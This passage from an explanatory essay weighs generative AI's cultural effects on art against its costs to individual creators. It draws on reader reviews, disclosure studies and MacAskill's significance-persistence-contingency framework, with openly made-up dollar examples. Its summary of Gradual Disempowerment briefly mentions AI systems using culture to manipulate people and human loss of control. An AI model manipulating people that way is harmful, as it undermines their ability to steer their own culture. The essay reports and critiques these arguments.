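Some reviewers pointed to solid evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, AI-generated pictures, or chatbot replies left in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing. Reviewers who said they suspected AI use complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did. A book's average rating could hide the problem. The book with the highest rate of accusations averaged 4.1 stars, though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

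Dibia deliberately collected critical reviews and took the ones Amazon users had voted most helpful, so these percentages don't show how often readers in general suspect AI. An accusation also doesn't prove that AI wrote a book. Together with the picture test, the reviews suggest that people often credit good work to humans and blame AI for bad work, whoever made it.

That habit might still encourage variety. A novelist who fears the insult has a reason to cut stock phrases, even if no AI wrote them. But writers may also give up techniques they use well because models use them too. According to To Vima, polish, lists of three and punchy line breaks can make readers suspect AI.

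### Why labels have to be reliable

A preference for human work can reward human makers only if buyers know which works are human. Suppose buyers would pay $10 extra for any picture they thought a person had made. In the blog's test, people judged 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI pictures to be human-made. A human picture would therefore earn an average premium of $6.30 and an AI picture $4.20, leaving the human artist an advantage of only $2.10. In the games market, where buyers couldn't tell the difference, human designers would gain no advantage.

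Voluntary labels help little if most people who use AI don't add them. Suppose AI makes half of all works and one in ten of those AI works carries a label. An unlabelled work then has a 53% chance (0.5/0.95) of being human-made. If nine in ten AI works carried a label, the chance would be 91% (0.5/0.55).

Disclosure seems closer to the first case. Dibia notes that none of the self-published novels with substantial AI text in the study of Amazon sales disclosed their AI use. In 2025, only 3.7% of the engineering articles that Cokyasar sampled in full included a statement about AI writing tools.

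Even an accurate yes-or-no label for AI use could discourage artistic direction. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* reports that creators put less of themselves into a work when they have to disclose AI use with a simple label, because they fear audiences won't recognise their contribution.

A fuller label could explain what the person did. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art described as a collaboration more than art described as AI-made, but less than human-made art. The writing experiments found no reliable benefit from such descriptions, so a fuller label may not remove the penalty.

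### Photography and Go

Photography is the best-known case of artists moving away from something a machine could do. Aaron Hertzmann notes in *When Machines Change Art* that many portrait painters turned their studios into photography studios. Photography also displaced painters who sold views of Italy to travellers. Some painters responded with hazier pictures, such as James McNeill Whistler's *Nocturnes*. Photographers who wanted recognition as artists then imitated those paintings.

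So photographers could copy at least part of the painters' new style, but it took skill and time. An image generator can imitate a new style within days, once someone gives it a few examples. Suppose an illustrator spends $24,000 developing a style that earns an extra $2,000 a month while nobody else offers it. The illustrator recovers the money after a year, but not if copies appear within a week and the extra income stops. To keep that income despite the copies, the illustrator would need buyers who care who made the picture and can check.

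Hertzmann acknowledges that a history of successful inventions may reflect selection bias. The essay also distinguishes short-run effects from long-run effects. About 20,000 musicians lost their jobs in cinemas within a few years of the first film with a soundtrack in 1927, while music written for particular films enriched cinema as an art.

The board game Go is a more recent comparison. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, professionals studied and adopted moves that AI programs favoured. But new moves don't necessarily make play more varied. If every professional adopts the same new opening, their games will look novel compared with those of 2015 but very similar to one another. A study of Go would need to measure both how much games differ from those of earlier years and how much they differ from others played in the same year.

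Go also differs from art in ways that make experiments easier. A player can find out whether a strange move helps them win, but a novelist has no such test for a strange ending. Novelists also compete with AI for readers, while Go players don't compete with it for prizes because professional tournaments don't admit programs.

### What models do badly and what they seldom do

Human artists could look for whatever models do badly. Time predicts a version of this, in which art becomes less polished. But models improve. In *AI speak*, the linguist Adam Aleksic describes obscure abbreviations in text messages that only people understand, but adds that "once the machines catch up, the meme dies". Malformed hands no longer give most AI pictures away. Looking for small errors like these was the most common strategy in the blog's test, and people who relied on it got only 62% right.

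Artists may also misjudge where they have an advantage. Before seeing the AI's idea for a game, amateurs in Conlon and Schwardmann's market expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups' games fetched less than the AI's. Buyers rated the AI's games higher for creativity as well as polish, and no group of exceptional human designers made games that beat the AI's best.

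Artists may find a more lasting opening in work that models seldom produce. An image generator might draw a villain's kitchen perfectly but never put one on a fantasy cover unless asked to. Patel and colleagues found that newer models' answers were more alike than older ones', so many subjects may stay rare even as models improve. Once the kitchen cover succeeds, others can copy it, and the artist has to find something else. The editing chains suggest that people can keep finding changes for a while, but nobody has shown that an artist could earn a living this way.

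Some artists may be able to rely on their audience knowing who they are. Hertzmann expects older forms to survive as rarer and more special events, such as live concerts and sales of hand-drawn art. People at a concert can see who is playing, so they don't need a label.

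## Weighing lasting cultural effects against effects on individuals

Recorded music might become duller while a musician with loyal concertgoers kept a good income, and thousands of illustrators might lose their jobs while the culture stayed lively. Judging which loss matters more requires a common scale, which takes four estimates for each effect: how many people it reaches, how much it matters to each of them in a year, how long it lasts, and how much of it would have happened anyway.

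### Significance, persistence and contingency

The philosopher William MacAskill names these quantities in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about how present choices affect the distant future. Significance is the value or harm that a state of affairs adds per year, so it combines the number of people affected with the effect on each. Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts. Contingency is how much it depends on the event in question, rather than being something that would have happened anyway.

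MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn the terms into formulas. If a state of affairs contributes a total value *V* over a time *T*, and the event changes these by Δ*V* and Δ*T*, then

significance = Δ*V*/Δ*T*, persistence = *T*, contingency = Δ*T*/*T*

The product of the three is Δ*V*, the difference the event made.

Suppose that with generative media, book covers look alike for 20 years, which costs readers $3 billion a year. Without generative media, covers would have looked just as alike for eight of those years because publishers copy one another's bestsellers. Significance is $3 billion a year, persistence is 20 years and contingency is 12/20, or 0.6. The product is $36 billion, the cost of the 12 extra years.

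The formulas suit events that make something last longer. If generative media worsened a sameness that would have lasted 20 years anyway, Δ*T* would be zero and significance would be undefined. For cases like this, MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative in which significance is *V*/*T* and contingency is Δ*V*/*V*. If the yearly cost of the sameness rose from $2 billion to $5 billion, significance would be $5 billion, persistence 20 years and contingency 0.6, for a total of $60 billion.

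They recommend the method mainly as a rule of thumb, because even rough estimates help when one event matters thousands of times more than another. The method is less decisive when the totals are close.

### A comparison in dollars

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose generative media cost a million creators $2,000 a year each for ten years, a total of $20 billion. Suppose also that three billion people each lose cultural value worth $1 a year because what they read, watch and hear has become a little more uniform. Their combined loss is $3 billion in the first year. If the annual loss then shrinks by a fraction *f* every year, the long-run total is 3/*f* billion dollars.

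| Yearly fading of the cultural loss | Total cultural loss | First-year loss per person that would match the creators' $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $15 billion | $1.33 |
| 15% | $20 billion | $1.00 |
| 5% | $60 billion | $0.33 |
| 1% | $300 billion | $0.07 |

At $1 a person, the cultural loss is larger than the loss to individuals if it takes more than about four years to halve. If it fades by 5% a year, it reaches $24 billion in the first ten years, so the result doesn't depend on the distant future. Many governments give later costs less weight than present ones, but even discounted by 3% a year, the cultural loss is about $39 billion, compared with $18 billion for individuals.

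Someone who isn't sure how fast the loss will fade should average the possible totals rather than the rates. If annual rates of 20% and 5% are equally likely, the expected total is $37.5 billion, halfway between $15 billion and $60 billion. Using the average rate of 12.5% would give only $24 billion. MacAskill and colleagues' version for uncertain cases averages durations, which avoids this mistake. A loss that fades by 20% a year is equivalent to five years at full strength, and one that fades by 5% is equivalent to 20 years, so the expected duration is 12.5 years.

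The cultural effect could also be a gain. On the stock image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, people bought more images after AI arrived, and the images were more varied by at least one measure. If there is a 60% chance of a $60 billion cultural loss and a 40% chance of an equal gain, the expected loss is $12 billion, less than the creators lose.

The $1 is also a guess, but researchers could try to estimate this year's cultural loss from what people buy or say they would pay. They can find out how long the loss lasts only by waiting, so persistence is the least measured of the four quantities, and it can also change the total most.

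### How long a cultural loss might last

*The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on how quickly people forget particular works, based on citations of research papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. Attention dropped quickly while it depended on people talking about a work, then more slowly once it depended on written and other records. The first phase was shortest for music, at about 5.6 years, and longest for biographies, at 20 to 30 years.

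If part of a cultural loss also fades quickly and part fades slowly, early measurements could lead researchers to badly underestimate the total. Suppose $2.4 billion of the first year's $3 billion loss fades by 20% a year and the other $0.6 billion by 1%. After a year, the loss has shrunk by about 16%, and a researcher who expected that rate to continue would predict a total of $18.5 billion. The true total is $72 billion, of which $60 billion comes from the part that fades slowly.

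Candia and colleagues measured attention to works, though, and a work's influence can last much longer than the attention it gets. People may forget a song within ten years, but musicians who grew up with it may use its chord changes for another forty years.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) responds to a common objection to worrying about the far future, which is that effects "wash out" because history has always been in flux. It argues that the flux could end, as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. For example, a government might use advanced AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely, or rulers who no longer aged might never hand over power. These examples require technology far beyond an image generator and somebody who wants to keep society as it is, whereas nobody is trying to permanently preserve artistic conventions such as castles on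 fantasy covers. The argument applies better to a culture's values, which people could pass on unchanged if they could choose what future AI systems, or even their own children, would want.

Some of the loss might have happened without AI. *The future of art* points out that modern societies gave up communal storytelling and honour codes despite their psychological benefits, and suggests that making art could become marginal in the same way. One of Bertram's commenters thinks art was becoming marginal before AI, on the grounds that fewer educated adults can name a famous poet or painter than in 1950, but gives no figures. If AI only brings a decline forward by five years, it is responsible for only five years of the loss, even if the decline is permanent. At $3 billion a year, that is $15 billion.

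### Reasons to put culture first

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden AI takeover. It defines culture broadly, to include beliefs and practices as well as art, and treats it as a collection of variants that spread when people copy them. Useful recipes and crafts often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Customs that did terrible damage to a community tended to disappear along with it. People had some protection from harmful culture, though never perfect, because culture couldn't survive without them. AI could weaken this protection by making, selecting and passing on cultural works itself.

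In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before but remain marginal in the surrounding society. They call such an outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be less able to steer their culture. In the extreme outcome, AI systems make culture mainly for one another, or use it to manipulate people.

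This argument is about who controls culture, so greater variety wouldn't answer it. AI systems could fill a streaming service with very different songs and still determine what nearly everyone hears.

Kulveit and colleagues also note that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, concludes that cultural loss is "self-concealing". People who grew up with generated songs may not miss a kind of music that never developed, though they would notice losing a job. In the dollar comparison, people might then report a smaller loss every year because they had got used to it, and a researcher would mistake this for the loss itself fading.

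This possibility is worth taking seriously, but it makes the claim hard to test, because people who are content with AI music may have had their tastes narrowed or may just like good songs. A partial test would be to play AI music and human-made music to people with very different amounts of exposure to AI music and compare their preferences.

Art may also matter as a connection between people. One essayist remembers feeling alone in being horrified when schoolmates crushed insects. *Lord of the Flies*, in which a group of boys kills one of its own in a frenzy, showed the essayist that somebody else had seen the same thing. A chatbot's scene about boys killing a beetle was decently written but gave no such comfort, because it had no author who had lived through anything like it. On this view, readers would lose something even if generated stories were endlessly varied and no novelist lost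 income. If fewer people could afford a career in art, readers would also be less likely to find an artist who shared their experiences. The essayist still suspects that the benefits of AI art outweigh these losses.

### Reasons to put individuals first

It is easier to establish that someone has lost income than that an art form failed to develop. A novelist can often name the client who stopped sending work, and a government or an AI company could compensate that novelist. Nobody can identify the people who would have loved a style of music that never emerged. The evidence on earnings is mixed, since some freelancers on Upwork lost income but American artists' earnings showed no general fall up to 2024. Researchers can at least check this evidence against payrolls and orders.

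The individual losses are also more serious for the people who bear them. Losing $2,000 may mean missing a rent payment, while few people would notice losing a dollar's worth of variety in a year. Some moral philosophers deny that any number of trivial losses can outweigh a grave one, so they wouldn't give the cultural loss more weight just because it totals $60 billion.

Cultural forecasts have a poor record. In a well-known story that *Time* repeats, the painter Paul Delaroche saw his first photograph in 1840 and declared, "From today, painting is dead!" Painters went on to develop Fauvism and Cubism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue that forecasts are getting worse even as measurement improves, because the models researchers use to describe a culture also influence it. For example, a chatbot that can describe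 this year's slang may affect which slang people use next year.

They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a particle's position more exactly leaves its momentum less certain. This is only an analogy, and the same article reports some successful predictions. In one, researchers used a language model trained on older text to simulate political partisans, and anticipated the arguments that real partisans made in later crises. Delaroche's mistake also doesn't show that painting was safe from every later technology. Because forecasts are poor, the margins of error should be wide, and they include very large losses.

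Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes things worse. People also organise, as Hollywood's screenwriters did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also have different laws and institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. This is a fair criticism, but resistance often fails. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

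Individuals also gain from generative media. If 100 million people who could not make pictures or songs before each got $20 worth of pleasure a year from doing so, they would gain $20 billion over ten years, the same amount the million creators lose. The total gains and losses would cancel out, but the creators would still be poorer. In a Mail & Guardian opinion piece, the writer welcomes cheap tools because they bring new people into art and put attractive things on ordinary walls, but doubts that AI art has lasting value.

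One of Bertram's commenters imagines a cartoonist who becomes paralysed and keeps working by describing pictures aloud to an AI trained on the earlier cartoons. The commenter who draws webcomics replies that most of the ideas come while drawing, so a comic made from a description would have less depth. That may be true, but the cartoonist would probably rather make those comics than none.

### What a price leaves out

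A dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that a 1% change in income matters equally to everyone. Under that assumption, if the audience earns twice as much as the creators on average, the creators' $20 billion counts as about $40 billion, and the cultural loss exceeds that only if the loss fades by less than 7.5% a year. If the audience is poorer than the creators, the creators' $20 billion counts for less than $20 billion.

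Prices also can't measure the value of art that doesn't exist yet. Nobody in 1840 could have said what Cubism was worth to them. Even for existing art, what people would pay is a poor measure of some kinds of value. A community that regards its songs as part of its identity may refuse to name a price, and a survey that recorded the refusal as zero would badly understate the songs' value.

Sahoo proposes that members of a community write an assessment of how an AI system affects their culture, and that regulators be required to respond to it formally. This avoids inventing a price for cultural values, but it doesn't specify how much weight regulators should give the assessment against a thousand lost jobs.

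Money values are still useful for showing what someone would have to believe to put culture first. With 5% fading, they need only think variety is worth more than 33 cents a year to the average person, which rises to $1.33 with 20% fading. People who disagree can then see whether they differ about how much variety matters or about how long the loss will last.

### Single projects and shared rules

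If the $60 billion loss came from 100 billion generated works, the average work would be responsible for 60 cents of it. A small game studio deciding whether to replace an illustrator has much better reasons to consider the illustrator's income, the quality of the pictures and the reaction of its players than its share of the cultural loss. A blogger who would never have hired an illustrator can reasonably ignore the cultural effect of one generated picture. The average is misleading for a hit film or a widely used schoolbook, since many later creators may copy it.

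The calculation is very different for a company whose model many of those makers use. A change to the model that reduced the total cultural loss by 1% would be worth $600 million, or $60 million if the loss had only a one-in-ten chance of being real. At those values, training methods that reward variety, such as DARLING, could be worth trying, particularly if they reduce quality only slightly. Streaming services and online bookshops are in a similar position, because one recommendation rule affects millions of choices.

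Norms can also influence many makers at once. The novelist Brandon Sanderson, quoted in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, argues that people decide what art is, so however many manuscripts machines produce, "all we have to do is say 'no.'" Collective refusal is hard, because anyone who breaks the agreement still gets a decent picture quickly. Strict norms can also hurt people who followed them, like the artists at Goonswarm who lost their game over someone else's promotional art. A milder norm, such as coming up with your own idea before asking a model for one, might preserve a good deal of variety and be easier to follow.

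Governments have stronger tools, but these carry larger risks. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content humans make, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule when it prevents more valuable uses. They also warn that a state with the power to protect culture could use that power to control what people say.

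Sahoo goes further and proposes an index of human influence over culture. It would combine the human share of popular works, the human share of decisions about what people see, the amount of cultural contact people have with each other rather than with AI, and the variety of AI output compared with human work. A sharp fall in any of these within a year would trigger an official review. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot would set minimum levels of variety, and AI companies would have to share licensing revenue with human creators.

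The effect of a legal minimum for variety would depend heavily on how variety is measured. If regulators used a similarity score that rises with text length, a company might comply just by shortening its model's answers. Sahoo also wants to require regulators' approval before new kinds of AI cultural product are released. This would prevent some harm if the cultural effect is bad, but delay the benefits if it is good.

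Some measures make sense whichever loss is larger. Grants and paid apprenticeships would help beginners who are losing work now. If Bertram is right that major artists depend on many minor ones, they would also protect the culture a generation later. Platforms can try changes to their recommendations and reverse any that do harm. If only some platforms adopt rules that favour variety, researchers could compare how quickly variety recovers, which would provide some of the missing evidence on how long cultural effects last.
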